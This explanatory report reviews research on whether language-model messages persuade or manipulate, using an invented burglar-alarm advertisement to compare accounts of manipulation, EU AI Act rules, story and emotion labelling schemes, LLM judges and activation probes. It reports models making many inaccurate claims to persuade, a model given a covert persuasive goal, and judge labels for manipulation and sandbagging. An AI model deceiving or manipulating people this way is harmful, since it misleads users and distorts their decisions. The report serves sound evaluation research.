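Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the number of claims largely explains why some prompts work better than others. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point gain in persuasion. But the relationship is imperfect. The norms prompt produced almost as many claims as the debate prompt but did not increase persuasion, so the kind of claim probably matters too.

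When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the information prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. It also made about three times as many claims, so a typical conversation under that prompt contained roughly ten inaccurate ones, compared with about two under the others. The researchers had a model with web search rate the accuracy of the claims, and its ratings of a sample correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

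When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell but its persuasiveness did not rise, so the false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. Even so, the most persuasive prompt produced too many inaccurate claims to count as rational persuasion. An evaluator who looked only for emotional stories would miss a model that persuades by rapidly making many claims, some of them false.

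Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, who ran their own experiment on persuasive explanations, cite two other studies in which emotional messages from models also persuaded less than logical or unemotional ones. These studies make it less likely that the political result was due to one experiment's design, but they do not show how version C would compare with version A.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that asking for stories added nothing, but their results do not show that described situations have no effect, because they did not measure how frightening or moving the conversations were. A model following the information prompt could also describe many frightening situations. For example, "Burglars entered nine homes on this road while the families slept" is a checkable claim that describes a threat without using an emotional word.

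The political experiments mostly compared more information with less, using different prompts in conversations that averaged nine minutes. The alarm messages, which each take seconds to read, are used to test the effect of adding a scene to the same statistic.

Storytelling may also be a poor strategy for models in particular. A model has no personal experiences to share, so it must borrow or invent them. Listeners may also find a model less sympathetic than a human speaker, a possibility that Hackenburg and colleagues mention. They say that their results don't show storytelling to be weaker in general. An advertisement such as version C avoids the problem by describing a parent in the third person, without pretending that the model was there.

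### Explanations that increase trust without improving decisions

Calm prose can also influence people without telling a story. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) studied "narrative explanations", which are written in connected sentences but aren't stories with characters and events. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about each case and GPT-4o's prediction. Some received no explanation of the prediction, while others received a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive one.

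The explanations did not significantly change how often people were right. But people followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came with none. The increase for mildly persuasive explanations was not statistically significant, and extremely persuasive ones, which contained exaggerated and manipulative language, did not seem to increase it further.

One analysis suggests why greater reliance did not improve accuracy. Without an explanation, people followed correct predictions noticeably more often than incorrect ones. With an explanation, they followed both more often, and in some groups the increase was at least as large for incorrect predictions as for correct ones. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, so it needs to be replicated.

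The neutral explanations had the clearest effect on reliance, which is another reason not to use intense wording as a measure of influence. Because the task had right answers, researchers could also see that people followed the model more without deciding any better. If they had measured only agreement, they couldn't have told whether a message helped people judge well or merely led them to go along with it.

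### Superseded models and the missing comparison

Newer models have replaced all those used in these experiments. Appel and colleagues used stories written by GPT-3.5, and Chu and Liu used stories written by GPT-4. Marusich and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Chen and colleagues used four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3. The most advanced models in the political study were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and Grok-3. The finding that students wrote slightly more absorbing stories is probably the most dated, because it concerns the skill of GPT-3.5, the oldest model.

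In the political study, two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, more than the gain from any prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to how OpenAI trained the model after its initial training, not to its size. A developer therefore can't assume that a persuasion result for one version will hold for the next, even if the name stays the same.

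Marusich and colleagues used the same prompts to generate explanations with newer models. They found broadly similar text and prediction accuracy, and they expect people to respond in much the same way. This expectation is reasonable for short explanations of a prediction, but it would be riskier for stories, because two texts can score similarly on automatic measures while describing very different events.

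The main gap in this evidence is that none of these experiments changed only the situation described, and better models would not fix that. Chu and Liu changed the author, as did Appel and colleagues. Hackenburg and colleagues changed the instructions for a whole conversation, and Chen and colleagues added scenes together with emotional words, extra length and sometimes new evidence. The experiments support the claim that models can write stories that persuade about as well as human-written ones, but we cannot tell from them how much of that persuasion comes from the events described.

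These experiments tentatively suggest that readers of version C of the alarm message may be only slightly more willing to buy than readers of version A, or no more willing, but less likely to notice a mistake in the burglary rate. Chen and colleagues found this combination of a small change in convincingness and a larger change in scrutiny. Researchers who tested the alarm messages by asking only about buying could therefore easily conclude that the scene was harmless.

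## Telling manipulation from honest vividness

Suppose readers of version C are more frightened than readers of version A and slower to spot a mistake. An evaluator would still have to decide whether the message manipulated them, because a true and relevant scene can also inform people. Someone who has only seen a burglary rate may never have considered that a burglar could still be in the house when the family gets home.

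### Four accounts of manipulation, applied to version C

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation partly as getting around a person's capacity to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why this idea is hard to turn into a test. Taken literally, the definition covers little beyond the popular idea of subliminal messages and hypnosis. Guilt trips would not count, because the victim still thinks about what to do. Version C would not count either, since readers see every word and can weigh the price against the rate.

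A looser reading covers any influence that works through something other than reasons. Version C might then qualify, but so would graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking or texting while driving, which don't seem manipulative even when they contain no new information. Philosophers could avoid this result by treating some emotional appeals as rational, but they would then need a way to tell which ones, which was the original problem.

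*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. In version C, the company names its product and its price, and the scene is in plain view. But readers may not notice that picturing the scene has raised their estimate of the risk. Whether version C is manipulative therefore depends on whether the message itself has to be hidden or only its effect on the reader's judgement. If a hidden effect is enough, much ordinary description will also count as manipulation.

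A persuader can also hide how it chose its audience. *Online Manipulation* (2019) cites reports that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers when they felt "worthless". If the alarm company sent version C only to people who had just searched for news of a nearby burglary, the text would be the same, but readers would not know why they were seeing it.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is often plainly visible. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter to visit. He keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels, although his tactic is obvious. Klenk also points out that if manipulation required successful concealment, a salesman's appeal to a car buyer's pride would, oddly, not count as manipulation if the buyer saw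 through it, although the salesman had done exactly the same thing. An evaluator who measures propensity by counting attempts therefore needs a definition that doesn't depend on whether the reader notices the manipulation.

Robert Noggle, in a 1996 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells too much on something less relevant to the choice, and an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation. Version C would be manipulative on this account if the company meant it to make readers overestimate the burglary rate, forget the 988 homes without a break-in, or feel more fear than the risk warrants.

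This is the most useful account for an evaluator, because researchers can measure whether readers hold a false belief about the rate. But philosophers disagree about whose standards to apply. Suppose the person who wrote version C sincerely believed that burglars break into half of all homes. The readers' fear would then be appropriate by that person's standards but excessive by objective ones. Objective standards are easier to apply to a language model, because its beliefs about burglary may be hard to establish.

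Noggle's account also doesn't easily cover nagging and peer pressure, which can work without creating any false belief or misplaced emotion. In 2025 he extended it to include pressure that gets people to act against their better judgement.

Klenk instead describes manipulation as careless influence. Someone manipulates another person if they try to make that person do, think or feel something without caring whether their method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. Their influence is careless if they would have chosen the same method even if it revealed no reasons.

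Suppose two companies publish version C word for word. One chose the scene because its customers didn't realise that burglars are sometimes still inside. The other had a model write 500 openings and kept whichever sold the most alarms. On Klenk's account, only the second company manipulates its readers, so an evaluator can't judge from the text alone. They would also need to know how the developer prompted the model, what the model was rewarded for in training and how the output was selected. Klenk accepts that a lot of ordinary selling counts as manipulative on his account, but replies that manipulation is not always wrong. The account is therefore a poor basis for labelling a message harmful, though it does give evaluators a good reason to examine a model's training.

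Evaluators can assess a message without settling this dispute. Barnhill argues that in many practical cases, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the specific feature that prompted the accusation and asking whether it is a problem. In version C, an evaluator can check whether the scene is true, what risk readers infer from it, how useful the alarm is, how open the company is about its aim, and whether buyers later stand by their decision.

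### Is the scene true?

If a language model writes version C, the scene is invented unless the company supplied a real case. Inventing a scene isn't dishonest in itself, because readers can take "A parent comes home at six" as an illustration. But "Last Tuesday, a parent on your street came home at six" would be deceptive if nothing of the kind had happened.

When a message describes a vivid scene, the evaluator should look for a record of the event and then ask readers whether they think it took place. If many readers take an invented scene for a real one, the message has misled them, whatever its author intended. Adding the word "imagine" would probably correct that belief, but, like a "dramatisation" label, it might not weaken the scene's effect much.

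### Does the scene distort the risk?

A true scene can also mislead if it is unusual. For example, the company might pick the most frightening break-in of the past ten years. Version C also gives the burglary rate straight after the scene, so a reader could take 12 in 1,000 as the chance of coming home to an intruder. That figure covers every break-in, including those in which nobody meets the burglar. If one break-in in twelve resembled the scene, the chance of coming home to an intruder would be 1 in 1,000.

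To find out what readers infer, an evaluator could randomly assign 400 people to read version A or version C and then ask them, "Out of 1,000 homes in this area, how many will burglars break into next year?" All the figures in this table are invented, based on the assumptions that a household would value avoiding a break-in at $10,000, including the distress, and that the alarm prevents every break-in.

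| | Version A | Version C |
|---|---|---|
| Rate stated in the message, per 1,000 homes | 12 | 12 |
| Readers' median estimate, per 1,000 homes | 15 | 40 |
| Yearly value of the alarm at the stated rate | $120 | $120 |
| Yearly value of the alarm at the readers' estimate | $150 | $400 |
| Yearly price of the alarm | $360 | $360 |

Both groups saw the same rate, but only a typical reader of version C would conclude that the alarm is worth its price. Readers of version A also overestimated the risk a little, so the opening sentence of version C accounts for 25 of the 28 extra break-ins. The control with a locked door and a clean carpet would show how many of those 25 come from the threat.

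It would also help to ask readers to recall the stated figure, to check whether they forgot it. If readers of version C remember "12" but still expect 40, they have given the statistic too little weight, which is the fault in attention that Noggle describes.

### Does the alarm address the threat?

The scene gives readers a reason to buy only if the alarm would help in that situation, so an evaluator should look for evidence that monitored alarms prevent such break-ins or cut them short. If the alarm in the example stopped only half of all break-ins, it would be worth $60 a year at the true rate. Even at the exaggerated estimate of 40 in 1,000, it would be worth $200, well below the price.

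A true scene can also mislead about what to do by omitting cheaper alternatives, even if readers estimate the risk perfectly. The back door in version C is open, and if most local burglars enter through unlocked doors, a better lock might do as much good as the alarm.

### Do readers know the aim, and do they stand by the decision?

Version C refers to "our monitored alarm service", so its aim is fairly clear. The aim would be hidden if a home-safety chatbot recommended the same alarm for an undisclosed commission. Akbulut and colleagues studied something similar by giving the model a covert goal before it talked to participants. The evaluator can ask readers who is behind a message and what they want, then compare the answers with the facts. But a message with a disclosed aim can still be manipulative, as the father's guilt trip shows.

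The last check is to explain to buyers how the message worked and ask whether they still want the alarm. The explanation might be that people who read the opening scene expected 40 break-ins per 1,000 homes, but the recorded rate was 12. Buyers who read version A need a comparable explanation, because any reminder of a $360 bill will make some people cancel.

To continue the invented example, suppose 40 readers of version C sign up and 16 of them (40%) withdraw after the explanation, while 30 readers of version A sign up and 3 (10%) withdraw. That gap would suggest that the scene led some people to a decision they would not have made if they had clearly understood the risk. The check would add little work to existing studies, since Akbulut and colleagues already end their sessions with a debrief that includes a video and a compulsory quiz.

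Later endorsement is still imperfect evidence. Some buyers will defend a purchase to avoid admitting a mistake, and others could abandon a sensible decision because they were told the message was manipulative. People may also be glad that someone manipulated them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has left an abusive partner and is tempted to return, until a friend manipulates her into staying away. She might well approve afterwards, but it would have been better if the friend had found another way.

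### When fear fits the facts

These checks don't penalize a message for causing fear, which may be the right response to a burglary. If version C leaves readers with an accurate estimate of a real danger that the alarm reduces, it passes those checks however frightened they are. This mostly answers the objection that the checks treat vividness as suspicious. Another possible objection is that dry prose can mislead just as badly.

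The checks also work on dry messages. A company that wanted to play down burglary could write that 988 of every 1,000 homes had no break-in, which is equivalent to the rate in version A. Such wording can affect decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a "90% survival rate" than one described as having a "10% fatality rate". If readers of version A had estimated 4 break-ins per 1,000 homes and readers of version C had estimated 13, the plain version would have been the misleading one. The evaluator should also ask about the consequences of a break-in, because a bare rate may lead people to underestimate them.

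No check can establish how much fear is appropriate, or how much attention a reader should give to the scene. Two readers may both put the risk at 12 in 1,000, yet one may be unconcerned while the other loses sleep. Neither has a false belief, and there is no agreed standard for calling either reaction wrong. The checks can also miss repeated pressure. If a company sent an accurate version C every morning until people gave in, each copy might pass all five checks, so the whole series of messages needs a separate assessment.

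### What EU law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulation by AI systems. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by a German regulator. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published two days later, break it down into four conditions:

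1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

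All four conditions must hold, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The guidelines are not binding, but they explain how the Commission reads the law. No human has to intend the manipulation. A model might learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback that rewarded them. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

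According to the Commission, an informed decision requires understanding the available options and their risks and benefits. The Commission also cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. So the fact that the burglary rate in version C is true would not be a complete defence. Lawful persuasion may still appeal to emotions as well as reason, as long as it is transparent and accurate and leaves people able to judge for themselves. Advertising is not inherently manipulative. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the threshold for the ban is high and that some of its elements are very subjective.

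A 2026 amendment to Article 5 of the EU AI Act added two prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). They cover child sexual abuse material and sexual or intimate imagery of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The ban on manipulative techniques appears unchanged. The Commission also issued guidance in 2026 on high-risk systems, general-purpose AI and transparency (Mayer Brown, 2026), but its 2025 guidelines still seem to be the latest on manipulation.

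This law differs from an evaluation of the process mainly in requiring significant harm. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban doesn't cover this chatbot because it is unlikely to cause significant harm, but Akbulut and colleagues would still find process harm.

Version C would almost certainly fall outside the ban too, even if it failed every check, because an unnecessary $30 a month is a small loss for most households. The case for prohibition would be stronger if the company used AI to target older people whose judgement had declined and sold them services they couldn't afford. Article 5(1)(b) separately prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, although it also requires significant harm.

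Akbulut and colleagues deliberately measure less serious outcomes because researchers can't ethically cause participants significant harm, and because small individual losses may add up to a large loss for society. In the invented example, a household that buys the alarm pays $240 a year more than the alarm is worth to them. A million such households would lose $240 million a year. The Commission considers the number of people affected, but also holds that the effect on individuals must be significant in each case, so even this total might not meet its standard.

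EU consumer law has no such threshold. It prohibits misleading or aggressive commercial practices that are likely to lead an average consumer to buy something they otherwise would not. If the alarm company presented an invented break-in as real, it would probably have to worry more about consumer law than about the AI Act.

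## Labelling stories, threats and appraisals in text

A developer can't test every message from a model on hundreds of readers, so someone first has to pick out the messages that need testing. A word count would miss version C. Researchers have therefore developed labels for what a text describes, such as a story, a threat or a manipulative tactic. People can apply these labels by hand, but for large collections researchers usually train software or prompt a language model to do it.

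### Rating how much of a story a text contains

Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, labelled stories on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Seven students read 620 posts and comments, drawn from discussions that seemed rich in stories, and decided whether each one contained a story. They then divided into two groups and rated six features from 1 to 5:

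- **Agency:** clear, consistent characters drive the action.
- **Event sequencing:** the events have an order in time.
- **World-making:** the text builds up a setting, real or fictional.
- **Suspense:** the text hints at what may happen next and delays the outcome.
- **Curiosity:** the text leaves out something about past events that the reader wants to know.
- **Surprise:** unexpected information makes the reader revise their understanding of the story.

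None of these definitions mentions emotional words. Version C would probably score fairly high on curiosity (who opened the door?) and suspense (what happens if the parent goes in?). Version B, which has three emotional adjectives and no story, should score close to the minimum on all six.

The students often disagreed about what counts as a story. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.40, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement was consistent, however. When Nabhani and colleagues split the texts randomly in half, the students' order from strictest to most lenient was the same in both halves. Version C has only one sentence of story, so strict and lenient readers might well label it differently.

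Ratings of the six features were more reliable. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of the averaged ratings was 0.85 for agency and 0.83 for event sequencing, and between 0.67 and 0.72 for suspense, curiosity and surprise. Raters probably agreed less about the last three because these depend on how a reader would respond to the text.

World-making doesn't fit this pattern. Its reliability was the lowest, at 0.65, even though the raters' scores for it were the closest together. Only 8.7% of the texts had much world-making, so the raters mostly agreed that it was absent, and that agreement is weak evidence that they could judge its strength. The researchers dropped it from their later analyses, which therefore leave out a feature that version C relies on heavily, with its open door, mud and light.

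The researchers then trained small language models on 496 of the texts and tested them on the other 124. For comparison, they gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 a definition of each feature but no examples (zero-shot prompting). The table shows F1 scores for detecting whether each feature was present.

| Feature | Trained classifier | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 0.842 | 0.784 | 0.830 |
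| Agency | 0.714 | 0.493 | 0.486 |
| Event sequencing | 0.765 | 0.596 | 0.725 |
| Suspense | 0.771 | 0.565 | 0.197 |
| Curiosity | 0.871 | 0.733 | 0.468 |
| Surprise | 0.795 | 0.709 | 0.613 |

The trained classifiers scored highest in every comparison, though their lead over the larger Llama model on stories is too small to mean much with 124 texts. They were also trained on labels from the same students whose labels they were tested against, so they could learn how much suspense those students needed before giving a high rating. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a current model given a few labelled examples might do considerably better.

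### Stories and changed views on one forum

On ChangeMyView, a poster who has changed their mind replies with a delta (Δ) to the comment that persuaded them. Nabhani and colleagues ran their classifiers on 963,253 comments from 2013 to 2015 to see whether comments with more storytelling earned more deltas.

Each increase of one standard deviation in the story score multiplied the odds of a delta by 1.57, after adjustment for comment length and differences between the people involved. That would raise a 1% chance of a delta to about 1.6%. Curiosity had the strongest association of any single feature (an odds ratio of 1.82), followed by suspense (1.16). Event sequencing (1.06) and agency (1.03) made little difference, and more surprising comments were slightly less likely to earn a delta (0.89).

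Antoniak and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied the same forum using StorySeeker, their tool for detecting stories in online posts. They reported that the presence of a story did not correlate strongly with persuasive success. Nabhani and colleagues suggest that StorySeeker's yes-or-no label loses information, because it treats a comment that barely qualifies as a story the same as a fully developed one.

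The choice between a label and a score can't be the whole explanation. When Nabhani and colleagues reduced their own score to a yes-or-no label, they still found an odds ratio of 1.86. When some of the same researchers applied StorySeeker to a large set of ChangeMyView comments in 2025, they again found little association, although they also used its graded confidence scores. The choice of detector therefore seems to matter at least as much. StorySeeker was less accurate on the ARGUS texts than on its own texts, so it may have missed or mislabelled many of the forum's stories.

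Even a perfect detector could not show that stories changed anyone's mind, because the stories were not randomly assigned. People may tell stories mainly when they have relevant experience, which could also improve the rest of their argument. Posters may also be easier to persuade on personal topics, which attract more stories. Many forum comments are jokes, thanks or requests for clarification, which contain no story and have almost no chance of earning a delta. If the million or so comments include these, they alone would produce an association between stories and deltas, and adjusting for length would remove only part of it.

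### Appraisals: what an event means to someone

Labelling a text as a story doesn't indicate whether the story is alarming. Appraisal theory, a family of theories in psychology, offers a way to describe how alarming it is without relying on emotional words. It holds that emotions come from how a person evaluates an event, including whether it helps or threatens something they care about, whether they can do anything about it, whether they are sure what is happening, and who is responsible.

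The parent in version C faces a threat to a child, has limited control, doesn't know whether anyone is upstairs and would blame an intruder. Those answers suggest fear. If the same parent came home to a locked door and a clean carpet, the answers would suggest no strong emotion. A coder could therefore tell the two scenes apart by answering the questions from the parent's point of view, whatever adjectives the writer used.

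*Categorical Emotions or Appraisals* (Greschner, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compared appraisals with emotion names as predictors of how convincing people find an argument. The study used an existing collection of 800 short arguments. Five people had rated each argument while imagining they were at a town-hall meeting. Each of the 4,000 sets of ratings included the emotion the person felt, 15 appraisals and a convincingness score from 1 to 5.

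Three language models then predicted each person's convincingness score from the argument alone, the argument plus the emotion that person had reported, or the argument plus that person's appraisals. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

| Information given to the model | Mistral | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Argument and reported emotion | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
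| Argument and reported appraisals | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

In Greschner and colleagues' study, appraisals improved Mistral's and Llama's predictions more than emotion names did, but made Gemma's predictions worse than they were with no extra information. Emotion names improved all three models' predictions. The paper concludes that appraisals consistently outperform emotion names, but its results support this only for Mistral and Llama.

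The improvement may also be less impressive than it looks. Some of the 15 appraisals asked whether the argument was pleasant or whether its statements clashed with the reader's own standards. Someone who finds an argument unpleasant and contrary to their standards probably disagrees with it, so these answers nearly reveal the score the model had to predict.

The appraisals in this study also mostly concern the argument and its consequences for the reader, rather than an event in the text. None of them covers who is responsible or how certain the situation is. An evaluator of version C would need separate questions about the parent's situation and the reader's own, because a reader on the tenth floor could recognise that the parent is in danger but still feel safe.

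Appraisals are also hard to obtain without asking people. When the models estimated the appraisals themselves, their estimates correlated with readers' answers at only about 0.1 on average. The correlation was highest for pleasantness (about 0.3) and roughly zero for how easily the reader could live with the consequences, which is the closest of the 15 appraisals to control. Only Llama did better when predicting appraisals and convincingness together than when using the argument alone.

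Emotional reactions are hard to predict from text partly because readers differ. Of five people who read the same argument for subsidising stay-at-home fathers, two reported sadness and the others reported relief, disgust and joy. A model given only the text has no information about which reader's reaction it is predicting.

### What three manipulation schemes count

Other researchers label persuasive or manipulative tactics directly. Three schemes from 2026 show how differently they can define an appeal to fear.

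*Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores 15 broad features of persuasive writing, such as evidence, politeness and urgency, using 55 narrower measures. Most of these measures rely on word lists and simple patterns. The fear and threat measure is based on anxiety words and terms such as "threat", "danger" and "deadly". Even the measures related to storytelling depend on wording, with imagery measured by words for seeing and prompts such as "imagine", and characters by personal pronouns.

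Many of the measures turn a word count into a score with the formula 1 − e^(−0.5r), where r is the number of matches per 100 words. Suppose the fear list contained "terrifying" and "horrifying" but none of the words in version C. Version B would have 2 matches in 52 words, or 3.8 per 100, and would score 0.85, while version C would score 0.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their word lists underrepresent implicit framing and longer narrative structure, and they designed the index so that others can replace individual measures. Their "engagement" feature, which includes imagery and characters, was associated with less persuasive arguments in all four of their data sets, one of them from ChangeMyView. This is roughly the opposite of the ARGUS result. Gong and colleagues suggest that pronouns and similar markers may be poor signs of whether a reader is absorbed, which seems likely.

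To detect disinformation, *ExTax* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 17 labels: six for persuasion strategies, five for emotions and six for the roles people play in a story. Four language models answer yes or no for each label. The fear label covers language "designed to make readers feel scared or threatened", often by emphasising immediate risks. The anxiety label can cover descriptions of disturbing cases or hidden dangers in everyday life. One of the role labels includes victims harmed by circumstances beyond their control.

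A plainly told scene could fit these definitions, since none requires an emotional word. But the scheme defines all five emotion labels as language designed to bypass purely rational processing. A judge who notices that version C is frightening must therefore either call it manipulative or say it contains no fear. The scheme has no label for an accurate message that frightens people because the danger is real.

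*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores conversations from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies. It defines false urgency as creating "groundless panic" about deadlines, scarcity or missed opportunities. Emotional blackmail involves hinting at catastrophic consequences and using relationships or bad outcomes to amplify fear and force the other person to give in. These definitions depend on whether the panic is justified and what the speaker is trying to do, so a calm sentence can qualify. But Version C sets no deadline and threatens no relationship, so neither label fits it well. If the company presented an invented break-in as real, the label for fabrication would apply.

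| Scheme | What makes something an appeal to fear | Closest label for the scene in version C |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Index | Listed words | Imagery or characters, if the right words appear |
| ExTax | Apparent purpose of the language | Anxiety, or the victim role |
| CogManip | Purpose, pressure and lack of grounds | None, unless the scene is a fabrication |

None of the three has a label that records only that a text describes a threatening event. An evaluator needs one because people can agree that version C describes a threat but disagree about whether it manipulates anyone.

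### Language models as judges

ExTax and CogManip rely on LLM judges, as Akbulut and colleagues did. A judge's labels depend on how the researchers wrote the prompt, which usually contains a definition, the text to label and instructions for the answer.

The two prompts give opposite instructions for doubtful cases. Luo and colleagues tell their judges to be conservative and answer "No" when they are not fully sure. Yue and colleagues tell theirs "Do not give 0 lightly!" and cite one extra empathetic sentence as an example of subtle manipulation. The same judge model could therefore label much more of the same conversations as manipulative under one prompt than under the other. Comparing rates from different studies makes little sense without also comparing their prompts.

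The form of the question also affects the labels a model gives. Nabhani and colleagues asked two Llama models whether a feature was present and, in a separate run, how strong it was, and the two sets of answers often conflicted. After they converted the ratings to yes or no, the average agreement (kappa) was only 0.46 for the smaller model and 0.56 for the larger one.

Model judges often agree only modestly with people. Yue and colleagues compared scores from their judge, a version of GPT-4o, with human scores for 1,680 conversations and found a correlation of 0.459. The judge and the humans were therefore responding to some of the same things, but one set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Yue and colleagues nevertheless regard the correlation as strong evidence that the judge is reliable. The researchers had put each person's scores on a common scale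 because some people gave much higher scores than others, so the comparison can't show whether the judge's scores were too high or too low overall.

In the study by Greschner and colleagues, models greatly overestimated how often readers felt afraid. When a model labelled fear as the strongest emotion, the reader had reported fear only 5% to 8% of the time. An evaluator who used such a model to count frightening messages would greatly overcount them.

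A judge can also mistake caution for manipulation. When Yue and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and avoid steering the user, its scores for emotional blackmail and fabrication fell, but its score for "strategic sandbagging" rose. That label covers hiding an aim behind a show of neutrality, so the judge may have been penalising neutral language. The researchers also say that the increase may reflect cautious phrasing.

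Combining several judges reduces random errors. Luo and colleagues score each label by the share of their four models that answered yes, and move the score towards 0.5 when the models disagree, so that disputed labels have less influence. But if all four models share a bias, such as treating any mention of crime as an appeal to fear, they will agree on the wrong answer. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

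Better models will probably make some of these errors less often, but evaluators should still test a judge before relying on it. The alarm messages provide a simple test. A judge asked to rate the threat a text depicts should give A and B the same score, because they describe the same events, and likewise C and D. It should rate C above the version with the locked door. An evaluator could then repeat the test with several wordings of the prompt and discard any result that depends on the wording.

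### Detecting emotion inside a model

Researchers can look for a label in a model's internal activity instead of asking the model for one. A language model processes text through a series of layers, which pass along long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on these numbers. If the probe can separate frightening texts from neutral ones, the activations contain information that distinguishes them.

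*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tested probes on 96 emotional scenes written without emotion words and 96 neutral controls, a set that later grew into the AIPsy-Affect collection. In all six models tested, which were fairly small and came from the Llama and Gemma families, the probe scored the emotional scene higher than the neutral one in essentially every pairing. It reached this level within the first 9% to 38% of the model's layers.

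VADER and DistilRoBERTa had done this much less reliably on the larger collection. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because Keeman trained them on scenes of this kind, whereas the other tools had not been trained on any. Still, the models clearly contained the information that word lists miss.

The probe did not classify passages as emotional just because they were detailed. Keeman tested it on 24 neutral passages with as much sensory detail as the emotional scenes, and it classified none of them as emotional. It gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional scenes.

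Probes identified the particular emotion less accurately in scenes without emotion words. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes for eight emotions scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on these scenes and about 1 on texts that used words such as "devastated" and "furious". The gap was widest in the smallest models.

A single author wrote all the scenes and their controls, so a probe with thousands of numbers to draw on could separate the two sets by some other regular difference in how that author writes. Keeman partly addressed this by training probes to recognise the eight emotions in texts by other people that contained emotion words, then applying them to the scenes. These probes scored between 0.81 and 0.94, so at least some of what they had learned was not specific to one author's style.

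The probe measures how a model represents a text, and its training labels came from the author's intentions, not from anyone's reported feelings. Even a perfect probe would not show that version C affects a reader, because people can recognise that a scene is frightening without being frightened by it.

Probes could still be useful for screening. A developer with access to a model's activations could use probes to search a million of the model's messages for scenes like the one in version C, then test a sample of the matching messages on readers.

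### A coding sheet for versions B and C

This coding sheet for this kind of message draws on several of these methods. It records emotional wording separately from the situation and does not include an overall verdict on manipulation. Coders score each item 0 (absent), 1 (present but slight or only implied) or 2 (clear), except for the word count and the last row.

| Item | Version B | Version C |
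|---|---|---|
| Emotional words (count) | 3 | 0 |
| Particular characters | 0: homes in general | 2: a parent and a toddler |
| Events in sequence | 0: a yearly total | 2: they come home, then find the door open |
| Unanswered question | 0 | 2: is someone upstairs? |
| Harm depicted | 1: break-ins, with no consequences | 2: a child may meet an intruder |
| Lack of control | 0: not described | 1: the parent could still leave |
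| Uncertainty about the danger | 0: not described | 2: the intruder may still be there |
| Someone to blame | 1: burglars in general | 1: an unseen burglar |
| Claim that the alarm works | 0 | 0 |
| Facts to check | The burglary rate | The burglary rate, and whether the scene is real or typical |

At least two people should fill in the sheet independently, since even trained readers disagree about what counts as a story. Deleting the emotional words before anyone scores the situation would also help, because "terrifying" could lead a coder to score version B higher for harm than its events justify. Without those words, B is almost identical to A and should get the same scores.

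## Experiments that separate the situation from the wording

A coding sheet can record that version B has three emotional words and version C has a frightening scene, but it takes an experiment to find out which of these changes what readers do. The four alarm messages already form one, because they present each of two situations in each of two kinds of wording.

### The two-by-two design

Researchers could randomly assign each reader to one version and ask how willing they are to buy the alarm, from 0 to 10. Suppose the average answers, all invented, come out like this:

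| | Plain wording | Emotional wording |
|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | A: 4.0 | B: 4.1 |
| Break-in scene | C: 4.6 | D: 4.5 |

The researchers would then fit this model to the individual answers:

Y = b0 + b1·Situation + b2·Wording + b3·Situation×Wording + participant + scenario + error

Y is one person's answer. Situation is 0 for plain facts and 1 for the scene, and Wording is 0 for plain and 1 for emotional. The coefficients follow from the table:

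- b0 is the average for version A, 4.0.
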